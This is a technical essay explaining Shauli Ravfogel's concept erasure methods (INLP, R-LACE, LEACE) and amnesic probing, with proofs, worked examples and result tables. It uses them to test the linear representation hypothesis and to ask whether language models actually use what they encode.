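# What Shauli Ravfogel's concept erasure research shows about linear representations in neural networks

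## Linear encoding and how erasure tests it

Concept erasure aims to remove one kind of information from a neural network's internal representations while changing everything else as little as possible. The information might be a word's grammatical category or the gender of the person a text describes. Much of the early interest came from fairness, because people wanted classifiers that could not base a decision about a job applicant on gender or race. Erasure is also useful as an experiment. When a researcher deletes a known part of a representation and a piece of information disappears with it, the researcher learns something about how the network encoded that information.

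Shauli Ravfogel did much of this work as a doctoral student of Yoav Goldberg at Bar-Ilan University, and surveyed it in a Stanford seminar talk, *Identifying and Neutralizing Concepts in Neural Representations* (2024). Ravfogel is first author of the papers introducing two erasure methods, Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP, 2020) and Relaxed Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure (R-LACE, 2022; see Ravfogel's *Publications* page). Nora Belrose is first author of the paper introducing a third, Least-Squares Concept Erasure (LEACE, 2023), and Ravfogel is a co-author.

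### Representations, probes and projections

A language model turns each word it processes into a list of numbers, often several hundred or several thousand, and recomputes that list at every layer. The list at a given layer is the word's representation. Since a list of d numbers is also a point in d-dimensional space, researchers can measure the distance and direction from one representation to another, and can average representations. A concept is a property that a researcher has labelled in the inputs, such as whether each word is a noun or a verb. The average representation of all the nouns is the class mean for nouns.

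A linear probe is the simplest tool for finding a concept in these numbers. It multiplies each number in the representation by a fixed weight, adds the results and a constant, and predicts one class if the total is above zero and the other if it is below. Training finds weights that predict the labels well. Geometrically, the probe divides the space in two with a flat boundary.

A projection deletes part of a vector. For example, it can drop the height of a point in a room and keep its position on the floor. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) explains how projection relates to probes. A probe with weight vector w responds only to the part of a representation x that lies along w. Replacing x with x − (w·x / w·w) w removes that part, so the probe gives every input the same score. A new probe trained on the result may still succeed, because other directions can carry some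 of the same information. The three erasure methods differ in how they choose what to delete.

### Three senses of "linear"

The idea that networks encode concepts as directions is older than today's language models. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues noticed that in the word vectors of a small neural language model, the difference between "king" and "queen" was roughly the same as the difference between "man" and "woman". The early evidence was patchy. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026), a popular set of word vectors called GloVe solved 75% of one collection of such analogies but under 30% of a larger one. The label "linear representation hypothesis" spread only after 2022, but it did so quickly, and Lee, Canby and colleagues count 447 new papers using it in 2025.

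Those papers do not all mean the same thing by it. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three senses:

- Subspace: a concept is a line in the space. Subtract "man" from "woman", "king" from "queen", and so on through all such pairs, and the differences all point the same way.
- Measurement: a linear probe can recover the concept. The log-odds that the next word will be French, say, are a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation.
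- Intervention: adding a fixed vector changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone, so that the output switches from English to French without a king becoming a queen.

A concept that is linear in one of these senses is not obviously linear in the others. Park and colleagues proved a connection for the last layer of a language model, where the model scores each candidate next word by taking the dot product of a context vector and a word vector. If the vector differences between male/female word pairs all point in the same direction, that direction supplies the weights of a probe for gender on the context vector. The vector that changes the concept is generally different, because it must have a positive dot product with the male/female direction and a zero dot product with the direction of every concept that can vary independently of gender. These proofs cover only the last layer, as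 Lee and colleagues point out, whereas experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers.

A probe and a steering vector are easy to confuse because both are lists of d numbers. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) distinguish them by asking how each changes when the same representations are expressed in different units. Multiplying the first number of every representation by ten leaves the information unchanged, but a vector that carries "man" to "woman" then needs a first entry ten times as large, and a probe needs a first weight ten times as small to give the same scores. Yao and colleagues conclude that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of claims, and that evidence for one does not automatically count for another.

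Whether a concept appears to be linearly encoded can also depend on how the researcher defines it. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment by Neel Nanda and colleagues on a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62–75% accuracy. With the same network and board, probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%. Lee and colleagues therefore want any claim of linearity to specify the model, layer, concept and data.

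### Directions and circles

The hypothesis is also ambiguous in how much it covers. In its weak form, some concepts have a linear representation, and there are many documented cases, including sentiment, truthfulness, the latitude and longitude of places, and political leaning. In its strong form, every feature that a network uses is a single direction, so one good counterexample would refute it. Lee and colleagues fairly object that the weak form is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can reply to any counterexample that it was not one of the "some".

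In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found circular features in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite each representation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. They then grouped dictionary vectors that pointed in similar directions and examined the space each group spanned. In both models, the days of the week lay in calendar order around a circle in one of these spaces, and the months did the same in another.

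A single direction cannot represent the circle of weekdays. If an axis runs from the centre of the circle through Monday, then Tuesday and Sunday fall on the same point of that axis, and Wednesday and Saturday share another. It takes two coordinates to tell the days apart and keep their circular order. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if it can't be split into independent features, as latitude and longitude can, or into separate directions with only one active at a time, as dog breeds could be. The weekday circle scored high on their measures of irreducibility.

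The circle also affects Mistral 7B's answers. The model correctly answered 31 of 49 questions like "Two days from Monday is" and 125 of 144 similar questions about months. Moving the starting day's representation to another day's place on the circle in the early layers shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole representation at the same layer.

Researchers disagree about whether the circle of days is continuous. Engels and colleagues found that the representation of "very early on Monday" shifted towards Sunday, which suggested that the circle represents continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested that reading in *Spokes, not a Ring*, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. Adding a clock time moved a day's representation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, about as far as irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart.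 Moving a representation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. They conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle, with nothing meaningful in between.

I think the counterexample to the strong form stands, even if we treat the days as seven features with one direction each. Seven directions in one plane overlap heavily, whereas one-dimensional features are usually pictured as nearly at right angles to each other. Treating the days as separate features would also make their calendar order a coincidence.

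The circle formed by the days of the week shows that a concept can take up more than one direction. Engels and colleagues note in a footnote that the representation is still linear in the sense that the days lie in a low-dimensional flat subspace. A projection can delete a plane as easily as a line, so circles pose no special difficulty for linear erasure.

### What it takes to defeat every linear probe

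Using erasure to test whether a concept is linearly encoded requires a precise definition of successful erasure. In 2020, Ravfogel and colleagues used a definition based on accuracy, in which a concept was "linearly guarded" if no linear classifier could predict it more accurately than always guessing the most common class. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, based their main definition on loss instead, and Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, generalised that definition.

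A loss is a penalty that grows as a prediction gets further from the truth. It is convex if the penalty for the average of two predictions is never more than the average of their penalties. Cross-entropy and squared error, the usual losses for training probes, are both convex. A linear predictor of a label Z from a representation X outputs b + WX, where W is the weights and b is a constant. If W is zero, the output is the same for every X. X linearly guards Z when, for every convex loss, no choice of W and b achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction.

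Belrose and colleagues proved that X linearly guards Z exactly when all the class means are equal, so comparing those means is enough, without checking every predictor under every convex loss.

One half of the proof takes three lines. It relies on Jensen's inequality, which states that the average value of a convex function is at least its value at the average. Take any linear predictor and any convex loss L. Then

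E[L(b + WX, Z)]
≥ E[L(b + W·E[X | Z], Z)]
= E[L(b + W·E[X], Z)].

The inequality replaces every representation with the mean of its class, which never raises the expected loss. Because the predictor is linear, its average output over a class equals its output at the class mean. The last line uses the assumption that all class means equal the overall mean E[X]. The resulting prediction, b + W·E[X], is the same for every input, so for every linear predictor there is a constant guess that does at least as well.

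For the other direction, suppose that no linear predictor beats the best constant guess on cross-entropy. The best constant guess gives each class its overall frequency. If it is optimal, then a tiny change in the weights cannot reduce the loss, so the slope of the loss with respect to the weights must be zero there. For class i, that slope works out to

P(Z = i) · (E[X] − E[X | Z = i]),

and it vanishes only if the mean of class i equals the overall mean. Apart from its sign, the expression is also the covariance between the representation and the indicator for class i, a number that is 1 for members of the class and 0 for everything else. Equal class means and zero covariance between representation and label are therefore the same condition.

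For the purposes of erasure, then, a concept is linearly encoded exactly when its class means differ. With two classes, any linear map that sends the difference between the means to zero hides the concept from every linear probe, in the sense of the definition. A difference in means therefore satisfies the measurement sense of the hypothesis. This is much weaker than the subspace sense, which requires the difference within each matched pair to point the same way. It also leaves open whether the network uses the difference.

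Checking only whether the two averages differ is also a low bar. If a finite set of words is labelled by coin toss, the averages of the two groups will almost certainly differ a little. The size of the difference and how well it holds up on new data are more informative than whether it exists. The same caution applies after erasure, since an eraser equalises the means of the sample used to fit it but not necessarily those of new data, as He, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*.

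### A one-dimensional example

Suppose that each representation is a single number. The number is always 0 for members of class A, and +1 or −1 with equal chance for members of class B. The classes are equally common. Both classes have mean 0, so the number linearly guards the class.

The number still encodes the class, because its square is 0 for A and 1 for B. Squaring is not linear, so this doesn't contradict the theorem, but any network with a suitable nonlinear step could also recover the class.

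More surprisingly, a linear rule that predicts B whenever the number exceeds 0.5, and A otherwise, also does well. It gets every A and half of the Bs right, for 75% accuracy, compared with 50% for a constant guess. The concept would therefore not count as guarded under the 2020 definition. The theorem still holds because convex losses heavily penalize confident mistakes. A logistic probe with score 2x − 1 implements this rule, but its average cross-entropy is about 1.00, compared with 0.69 for a constant fifty-fifty guess. The probe confidently assigns the Bs at −1 to A, which raises the loss by more than all the correct answers lower it.

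The gap can be far wider. If 99 out of every 100 Bs are at +1 and the last one is at −99, the mean is still 0, but the 0.5 threshold is now right 99.5% of the time. A logistic probe trained to its optimum on these data would still give a constant output, and a researcher might report that the concept was gone. He and colleagues point out that, in general, a fitted logistic probe returns a constant score by construction, while other linear scores may still rank the two classes well. Real representations rarely have outliers this extreme, but the theorem doesn't exclude them.

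If the guarantee is only approximate, a probe can still have perfect accuracy. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell imagine one that always gives the correct label a probability just above one half, so it classifies every example correctly even though its loss is almost the same as a coin toss's.

They also show how linear parts can combine into a nonlinear classifier. If four equal clusters sit in the four quadrants of a plane and opposite quadrants share a class, the class means coincide at the centre. A classifier with four outputs can still compute one linear score per quadrant and pick the largest, which identifies the quadrant and therefore the class. Picking the largest score is a nonlinear step, even though each score is linear. Language models choose among thousands of possible next words in much the same way.

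## How many directions a concept occupies

If hiding a concept from linear probes only requires equal class means, removing one well-chosen direction should be enough to hide any concept with two values. Ravfogel and colleagues did not have the theorem about class means in 2020, and their first erasure method suggested that far more directions had to be removed.

### Deleting what the probe finds

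That method, INLP, alternates between training a probe and deleting its direction. For a concept with two values, the steps are:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the concept, and take its weight vector w.
2. Project every representation so that it has no component along w.
3. Train a new probe on the projected representations and delete its direction too.
4. Stop when a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common class.

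Each new weight vector is perpendicular to all the earlier ones, so with two classes, each round removes one dimension. With more than two, a probe has a weight vector for each class, and each round removes all of their directions.

In the INLP paper, Ravfogel and colleagues ran INLP on GloVe word vectors. They ranked common words by their component along the vector "he" minus "she", then labelled the 7,500 words at the "he" end male and the 7,500 at the "she" end female. A linear probe initially told the two groups apart with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds, its accuracy was 49.3%, which is chance. They also compared ten INLP rounds with deleting ten hand-picked vectors, such as "woman" minus "man" and "girl" minus "boy". A new probe was 54.4% accurate after the INLP rounds and 80.7% accurate after the hand-picked vectors were deleted. They concluded that the gender subspace spans "dozens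 to hundreds of orthogonal directions".

The labels were constructed so that "he" minus "she" separates the two groups perfectly. That vector was one of the ten hand-picked ones, yet a new probe still performed well after all ten were deleted. The components of word vectors are correlated, so words with a large component along "he" minus "she" also differ on average in other directions, and a new probe can use those differences.

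### The eraser and the probe as opponents

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, searched directly for the deletion that does the most harm to a retrained probe. Their method, R-LACE, is a game between two players. The eraser picks a projection P that deletes k dimensions, and the probe picks weights θ:

min over θ, max over P, of Σ loss(yₙ, θ·Pxₙ)

Here xₙ is a representation and yₙ its label. Training adjusts the probe to lower the loss and the eraser to raise it. The researcher sets k in advance.

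The probe is easy to optimize because the loss is convex in θ, but the eraser is harder because the average of two projections is usually not a projection. A projection of this kind multiplies each of a set of perpendicular directions by 0 or 1, whereas an average might multiply some by one half. During training, R-LACE allows these intermediate matrices, which form a convex set called the Fantope. Their multipliers lie between 0 and 1 and add up to a fixed total. The algorithm takes a gradient step for the probe, then one for the eraser, and moves P back to the nearest point of the Fantope. At the end, it converts P into a true projection.

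In practice the loss did not converge smoothly, so the researchers froze P at intervals, trained a probe against it until the probe stopped improving, and kept the P against which the probe performed worst.

On the GloVe vectors, deleting a single R-LACE direction reduced the accuracy of gender prediction to almost 50%, while deleting 20 INLP directions still left it above chance. The researchers also tested both methods on BERT, a 2018 language model, using its representations of short biographies. One probe predicted the gender of the person described and another predicted their profession.

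| Directions deleted from frozen BERT | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.32% | 79.14% |
| 1, by R-LACE | 52.48% | 78.86% |
| 1, by INLP | 98.98% | 79.09% |
| 100, by R-LACE | 52.77% | 77.28% |
| 100, by INLP | 53.21% | 71.94% |

Always guessing the more common gender would score 53.52%. INLP had to remove about 100 directions to bring gender prediction down to that level, by which point profession accuracy had fallen by seven points. The number of dimensions removed can't fully explain this drop, since removing 100 with R-LACE lowered profession accuracy by less than two points. INLP's later probes probably rely on features that predict gender only weakly and also help predict profession.

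In 2020, Ravfogel and colleagues hypothesized that capturing gender required many directions, because many perpendicular probes could each predict it. "Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure" (2022) corrected this hypothesis. It reported that removing a one-dimensional subspace eliminated all the gender information a linear classifier could use, although a nonlinear classifier could still predict gender.

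The paper also contains most of the explanation. The researchers solved the game exactly for linear regression. With centred data, the direction to delete is Xᵀy, the covariance between the representations and the label. INLP's first direction is (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, the weights of the best regression. The extra factor, (XᵀX)⁻¹, adjusts for the variances and correlations of the numbers in the representation, which improves prediction but turns the vector away from the direction to delete.

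### Projecting out the mean difference

With two classes, the covariance direction is the difference between the class means. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) proposed removing that direction with a single projection. On the GloVe gender task, a linear classifier was 50.6% accurate after this "mean projection". INLP took 14 rounds to reach 50.51%, so one projection lowered accuracy about as much as INLP, which had originally been run for 35 rounds.

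They attribute INLP's slowness partly to its usual probe, a support vector machine. The direction this kind of classifier finds depends on the points nearest the boundary between the classes, and may not reflect where most of each class lies.

The extra rounds also changed things that had nothing to do with gender. When Haghighatkhah and colleagues checked the three nearest neighbours of 40 random words, mean projection had changed 8 of the 120 neighbours and INLP had changed 43. In 2020, Ravfogel and colleagues had counted one side effect of INLP as a benefit. INLP made the similarities between word vectors agree better with human judgements, raising the correlation from 0.373 to 0.489. But most of this improvement evidently came from having fewer dimensions, since 35 random projections raised the correlation to 0.447 on average, and one mean projection followed by 34 random ones raised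 it to 0.478.

A two-dimensional example shows why the best probe gives the wrong direction to delete. Suppose two equally common classes have means (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Each coordinate has independent Gaussian noise, with variance 1 in the first and 4 in the second. Because the second coordinate is noisier, the best probe gives it a quarter of the first coordinate's weight. The probe points along (1, 1/4) and is 86.8% accurate.

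INLP deletes the probe's direction, which leaves the points on a line through (1, −4), with the class means 0.73 to either side of the centre. The noise along that line has a standard deviation of 1.96, so the classes overlap heavily, but a new probe is still 64.5% accurate. INLP therefore needs a second round, which deletes everything that is left because the data has only two dimensions.

Deleting the direction (1, 1) reduces accuracy to 50% in one step, because it leaves only the difference between the two coordinates, x₁ − x₂, which has the same distribution in both classes.

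If both coordinates were equally noisy, the best probe would point along (1, 1), and INLP would finish in one round. In general, an orthogonal projection hides a two-class concept only if the mean difference lies in the deleted subspace, so INLP has to keep deleting probe directions until their span contains the mean difference. The number of rounds depends on the shape of the noise and on which probe the researcher trains.

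Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) explain the mismatch in general terms in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. They describe a representation as a sum to which each feature contributes its own "representation vector", and they recover each feature with a separate "probe vector". To work well, a probe vector must be nearly perpendicular to the representation vectors of the other features, but it need not point in the same direction as its own feature's representation vector. In the example above, the two vectors are 31 degrees apart.

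Garg and colleagues proved that the probe vector and the representation vector can even be almost perpendicular. If the cosine of the angle between them were 0.1, deleting the probe direction would shorten the representation vector by only half a percent. But the proof's construction requires long vectors, because when both vectors have length close to 1, they must point in nearly the same direction. The proof shows how badly deleting a probe direction could fail, but not how often real networks come close to that case.

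### LEACE: the smallest sufficient edit

Mean projection hides the concept, but it moves the representations further than necessary. LEACE avoids this with the formula

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[X]).

Subtracting the overall mean E[X] centres the data. W then whitens the data by rescaling and mixing the coordinates until each has variance 1 and no two are correlated. The orthogonal projection P keeps only the part of the whitened vector that lies in the space spanned by the differences between class means. W⁺ undoes the whitening, and the formula subtracts the result from x.

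Whitening removes the conflict between predicting and deleting. Once all directions have equal variance and no correlation, the factor (XᵀX)⁻¹ no longer turns the regression weights, so the best least-squares probe points along the mean difference. In the original coordinates, LEACE measures each point along the probe direction and moves it along the mean difference. For the two-dimensional example, the formula becomes

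r(x) = x − ((4x₁ + x₂)/5) · (1, 1).

Mean projection also moves points along (1, 1), but by (x₁ + x₂)/2, which includes more of the second coordinate's noise. The table compares the edits and gives the mean squared distance each one moves the points.

| Edit | Measures along | Moves points along | Best accuracy afterwards | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, first round | (4, 1) | (4, 1) | 64.5% | 2.6 |
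| INLP, second round | everything left | everything left | 50% | 7.0 in total |
| Mean projection | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 50% | 4.5 |
| LEACE | (4, 1) | (1, 1) | 50% | 3.6 |

LEACE changes the points less than an orthogonal projection does. An orthogonal projection moves each point to the nearest place in the subspace that remains, but someone has to choose that subspace. To hide the concept, a linear map only has to send the mean differences to zero, so the designer can choose where the points land. *LEACE* includes a proof that its choice gives the smallest mean squared change, whether distance is measured with the ordinary inner product or any other.

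That guarantee applies to the average. LEACE can lengthen a centred vector, which an orthogonal projection never does. In the example, LEACE moves (2, −2) to (0.8, −3.2), which is further from the origin.

LEACE also gives a general upper limit on the number of dimensions that must be erased. With k classes, erasure must remove k differences, one between each class mean and the overall mean. Weighted by how common each class is, these differences add up to zero, so any one of them follows from the others and at most k − 1 are independent. Two classes need one dimension, and seven weekdays need at most six. If the weekday means differed only around the circle that Engels and colleagues found, two dimensions would be enough.

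In an experiment on BERT with 18 parts of speech, LEACE deleted 17 dimensions, and 20 rounds of INLP deleted 360. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) found a similar gap in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. To erase 41 types of grammatical relation from BERT, INLP used 779 directions, while mean projection and LEACE used 41 each. The base version of BERT has only 768 dimensions, so INLP's 779 directions can't all be independent, and it probably deleted nearly the whole space. INLP remains popular. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues counted 125 citations of it since 2024 in papers that mention neither alternative.

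### What a count of dimensions can show

The limit of k − 1 applies to any labelled vectors, whatever produced them. In the R-LACE paper, Ravfogel and colleagues also ran their method on the raw pixels of face photographs, with no neural network involved. Deleting one direction was enough to stop a linear classifier from detecting glasses, a smile or a beard. One direction would also be enough for labels assigned by coin toss. Gender takes one dimension in BERT because it was given two labels, so this result is not evidence that BERT stores gender in an especially simple way. With more than two classes, the count can be informative, because the class means may span far fewer than k − 1 dimensions. Sampling noise will usually raise the exact count to the limit, so it is better to look at how much the means differ in each dimension.

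*Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) looked for the difference between reasoning and factual recall in representations of 1,024 numbers. A one-dimensional projection matched the accuracy of a probe on all 1,024 to four decimal places, which the study treats as evidence that the encoding isn't spread over several directions. It limits this conclusion to "effective" dimensionality on its 400 examples. But a two-class linear probe also reduces each representation to one weighted sum, so it too uses a single direction. The match shows that a simple method found a direction that classifies as accurately as the trained probe's. In the two-dimensional example, a probe along the mean difference is 81.4% accurate and the best probe is 86.8%, yet erasing the concept still takes only one dimension.

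Concepts can also share a one-dimensional subspace. If the class means for two concepts differ along similar directions, erasing one concept weakens the other. Pont and Garth (2026) measure this effect in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*. They erase the first concept with LEACE and record what fraction of a probe's advantage over a constant guess disappears for the second.

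### Redundancy without copies

Researchers who call an encoding redundant may mean that many directions predict the concept. INLP's long series of successful probes shows this kind of redundancy, but it is very common. Any direction that is not exactly perpendicular to the difference between the class means can help predict a two-class concept, and almost every direction meets that condition.

Suppose a space has 300 dimensions with equal noise in each, and two class means each lie five standard deviations from their midpoint. We can choose 300 mutually perpendicular directions that all make the same angle with the mean difference. A probe along any of them is about 61% accurate. Removing the direction of the mean difference reduces the accuracy of all 300 probes to chance.

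The space is also redundant in the sense that a small subspace accounts for all the linear signal, so deleting that subspace leaves a linear probe with nothing to use. Keeping only that subspace may still produce a worse probe, as the drop from 86.8% to 81.4% shows. The other dimension has no signal of its own, but its noise is correlated with the noise along the mean difference, and the best probe uses it to cancel some of that noise.

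Neither kind of redundancy shows that a network stores separate copies of a concept. In the two-dimensional example, two parts of a network could each compute the class, with independent errors, and store their results in separate coordinates. Deleting the direction (1, 1) would remove both copies, because only the difference between the coordinates would remain, and the class cancels out of that difference.

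If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, the same cloud of points has its whole class difference along one axis and only correlated noise along the other, as a network with a single copy of the concept might produce. Turning the axes changes neither the accuracy of the best probe nor the number of dimensions that must be removed, so these measurements cannot distinguish one copy from two. Distinguishing them requires evidence about which parts of the network write the concept and which later parts read it.

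## Whether the network uses what it encodes

A linear probe can detect information that the network never uses, because researchers train the probe to match their labels without involving the network's later layers. Suppose a representation has two numbers, the network's output depends only on the first, and the second records whether a word is a noun. A probe could identify nouns perfectly, but deleting the second number would not change the network's output.

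*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) cites two earlier findings that suggest probes can detect information the network doesn't use. Hewitt and Liang gave words arbitrary labels and found that probes could often predict those too, because a representation contains a lot of information about which word it stands for. Ravichander and colleagues found that models encode linguistic properties even when their task doesn't require them.

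### Deleting a concept and measuring the output

Amnesic probing directly tests whether a network uses a concept. The researcher erases the concept from the representations, passes the edited representations to the rest of the network, and measures how much worse the network performs. Elazar and colleagues used INLP to erase six linguistic properties from BERT's last layer, then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. In their main experiment, the input included the word BERT had to predict, so the unedited model was about 94% accurate.

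A drop in accuracy could have causes other than the missing label, so "Amnesic Probing" includes two controls. The first deletes the same number of random directions to measure how much accuracy drops from losing dimensions of any kind. The second restores the label by attaching a small vector for the correct label to each edited representation and retraining the word-prediction layer. If accuracy recovers, the missing label is enough to account for the loss.

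| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word prediction after erasure | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase start | 85.12% | 36 | 94.21% | 93.75% |
| Phrase end | 83.09% | 22 | 94.32% | 93.86% |
| Named entities | 93.53% | 133 | 83.14% | 92.56% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.34% | 264 | 61.92% | 89.65% |
| Fine part of speech | 89.50% | 585 | 12.31% | 56.47% |
| Dependency labels | 76.00% | 738 | 7.05% | 12.31% |

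A probe could identify where phrases start with 85.12% accuracy, compared with 59.25% for always guessing the more common answer. Yet erasing information about phrase starts barely changed the network's word prediction accuracy, which went from 94.00% to 94.21%. Erasing coarse part of speech (noun, verb and so on) reduced that accuracy from 94.12% to 61.92%, while random deletion reduced it only to 89.65%.

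The errors also looked like those of a model that had lost part-of-speech information. In a version of the experiment that hid the target word, accuracy fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say".

Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with importance for word prediction (the rank correlation was below 0.1 in absolute value). But with six data points, only a correlation of nearly 0.9 would have been statistically significant, so this result can't rule out a fairly strong relationship. The table supports the narrower conclusion that a property can be easy to read from a layer without mattering to later computation.

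The phrase result also applies only to the last layer. When Elazar and colleagues hid the target word and erased phrase boundaries from earlier layers, word prediction worsened most around layers 5 to 7. BERT may have finished using phrase boundaries by the last layer, and the information may simply remain there.

### Too many directions

The dependency result is much weaker evidence than the part-of-speech result. Dependency labels describe a word's grammatical relation to another word, such as subject or object. To erase them, INLP deleted 738 directions from a 768-dimensional space, and accuracy fell from 94.12% to 7.05%. Deleting 738 random directions lowered it to 12.31%, so nearly all of the fall could come from losing so much of the space. Giving the labels back raised accuracy only to 73.78%, so INLP had removed other useful information as well.

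Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated the experiment for three of the properties and compared INLP with mean projection and LEACE. The table shows word-prediction accuracy, which was 94.12% in the unedited model.

| Property | INLP | Random, matched to INLP | LEACE | Random, matched to LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 8.74% | 4.67% | 86.82% | 93.71% |
| Fine part of speech | 14.60% | 4.86% | 70.96% | 94.01% |
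| Coarse part of speech | 72.95% | 90.21% | 90.18% | 93.95% |

With INLP, random deletion did more damage than targeted deletion for two of the three properties, so the test provided no evidence that BERT used either of those two.

The random control was not a fair match, though, because removing 779 random directions from a 768-dimensional space leaves nothing. Its score of 4.67% is evidently that of a model that gives the same answer every time. INLP's directions overlap, so they remove less. In the version with hidden words, removing 738 of them lowered the rank of the representations by only 425.

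LEACE avoids the problem because it deletes so little. Random deletion on the same scale hardly affects BERT, while erasing any of the three properties lowers performance more. BERT therefore seems to depend on all three, but the size of the effect varies greatly with the erasure method. Erasing coarse part of speech reduces performance by 4 points with LEACE, compared with 21 in the new INLP run and 32 in the original one.

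Some of that difference may come from the loss of real information about part of speech, because LEACE leaves anything that only a nonlinear classifier could find, and INLP's extra deletions may have removed some of it. But a linear probe does no better than chance after LEACE, so the loss of linear information about part of speech cannot explain most of INLP's 32 points.

LEACE also gave better results on the label control, where giving dependency labels back restored accuracy to 96.58%, compared with 87.06% after INLP. This control is lenient because the retrained layer can learn to work around other damage, and because the correct label helps even an unedited model, by 3 to 4 points according to Elazar and colleagues.

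### Damage to a classifier that never used the concept

Matching the number of dimensions doesn't solve the deeper problem that concepts are correlated. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, showed how this affects INLP by testing it on classifiers that did not use the concept. In one experiment, the task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". They trained the classifier only on examples with the same value of the concept, so it had no reason to learn to use negation. Then they froze the classifier and erased negation with INLP.

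The classifier's accuracy fell to chance whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for erasure, even though erasure should have made no difference. A researcher using amnesic probing would have concluded that the classifier relied on negation.

Kumar and colleagues also proved that, even if the concept's own features predict it perfectly, a probe that maximises the margin between classes can give weight to correlated task features, because they widen the margin. Deleting the probe's direction then damages the task features too.

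LEACE has the same problem. Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, t for profession and c for gender. Each is +1 or −1 with equal frequency, and they agree for 80% of people. A classifier uses only t as its score. Hiding gender from every linear probe requires both genders to have the same mean representation, but t averages 0.6 for one gender and −0.6 for the other, so the eraser has to change t. LEACE replaces it with t − 0.6c. Everyone with t = 1 scored 1 before the edit, but afterwards they score 0.4 if c = 1 and 1.6 if c = −1.

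The classifier's output has changed even though it never used gender, and its score now depends on gender. INLP would do worse, because it would delete c first and then delete t as well, since t still predicts gender with 80% accuracy.

If a classifier's average score differs between two groups for any reason, any linear eraser must change its scores, because it equalises the groups' mean representations. A change in behaviour after erasure therefore shows only that the network used something linearly correlated with the concept. To conclude that it used the concept itself, a researcher has to rule out other correlated features.

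Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) found evidence of this side effect in language models. In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, they erased gender stereotypes about professions from the last layer of Llama models and measured the odds that the models would continue with "he" rather than "she". In Llama 3 8B, a one-unit increase in a profession's stereotype score originally multiplied the odds of "he" by 3.98. After erasure with LEACE, it multiplied them by 0.88, which is close to no effect. But LEACE also weakened the effect of factual gender, as in "waiter" and "waitress", from a factor of 19.02 to 7.68. Their method, SPLICE, erases one concept while preserving the representation's covariance with another. With SPLICE, the factor for factual gender was 13.43 in the same model, and it rose above its original level in two Llama 2 models.

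Researchers can also change a concept's value instead of deleting it, for example by turning a singular noun's representation into a plural one. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) compared the two approaches on how fully they altered the target concept and how well they preserved everything else. Every method involved a tradeoff between these goals, but methods that changed the value altered the concept more fully and were more reliable overall than methods that deleted it.

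### Erasing a concept from every layer

Where a network appears to use a concept also depends on how the researcher erases it. In *LEACE*, Belrose and her co-authors used INLP and LEACE to erase part of speech from one layer of BERT at a time. INLP, which deleted 360 dimensions, did the most damage at layer 6. LEACE, which deleted only 17, had mild effects up to layer 8 and did the most damage at layer 11. Elazar and colleagues had also found the largest effect at layer 11 when they used INLP and subtracted the damage done by random deletion.

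If erasing a concept from an early layer has little effect, the network may still use the concept there, because later layers can rebuild it. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part of speech from any one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 points of accuracy. The later layers are nonlinear, so they can use information that a linear eraser leaves behind.

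Concept scrubbing, which *LEACE* introduced, addresses this by erasing the concept from the input to every layer. It fits an eraser for the first layer, applies it, runs the edited representations through that layer, and then fits the next eraser to the output. It works in this order because each edit changes the inputs to later layers.

The researchers scrubbed part of speech from seven language models and measured their loss in bits per byte of text. LLaMA 30B's loss rose from 0.62 to 1.96, while erasing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.62. They took this as strong evidence that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information.

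The Pythia results are a reason for caution about the size of the effect. A baseline that predicts words from their frequency alone scored 2.66 bits per byte on the Pythia data. After scrubbing, three of the four Pythia models did worse, at 2.79, 3.57 and 3.20. Missing information alone can't explain that, since a model with no information about the context could still predict from word frequencies. The frozen layers must have been responding badly to inputs unlike any in their training. The LLaMA models stayed below their baseline of 2.90, but the same problem could account for part of their increase.

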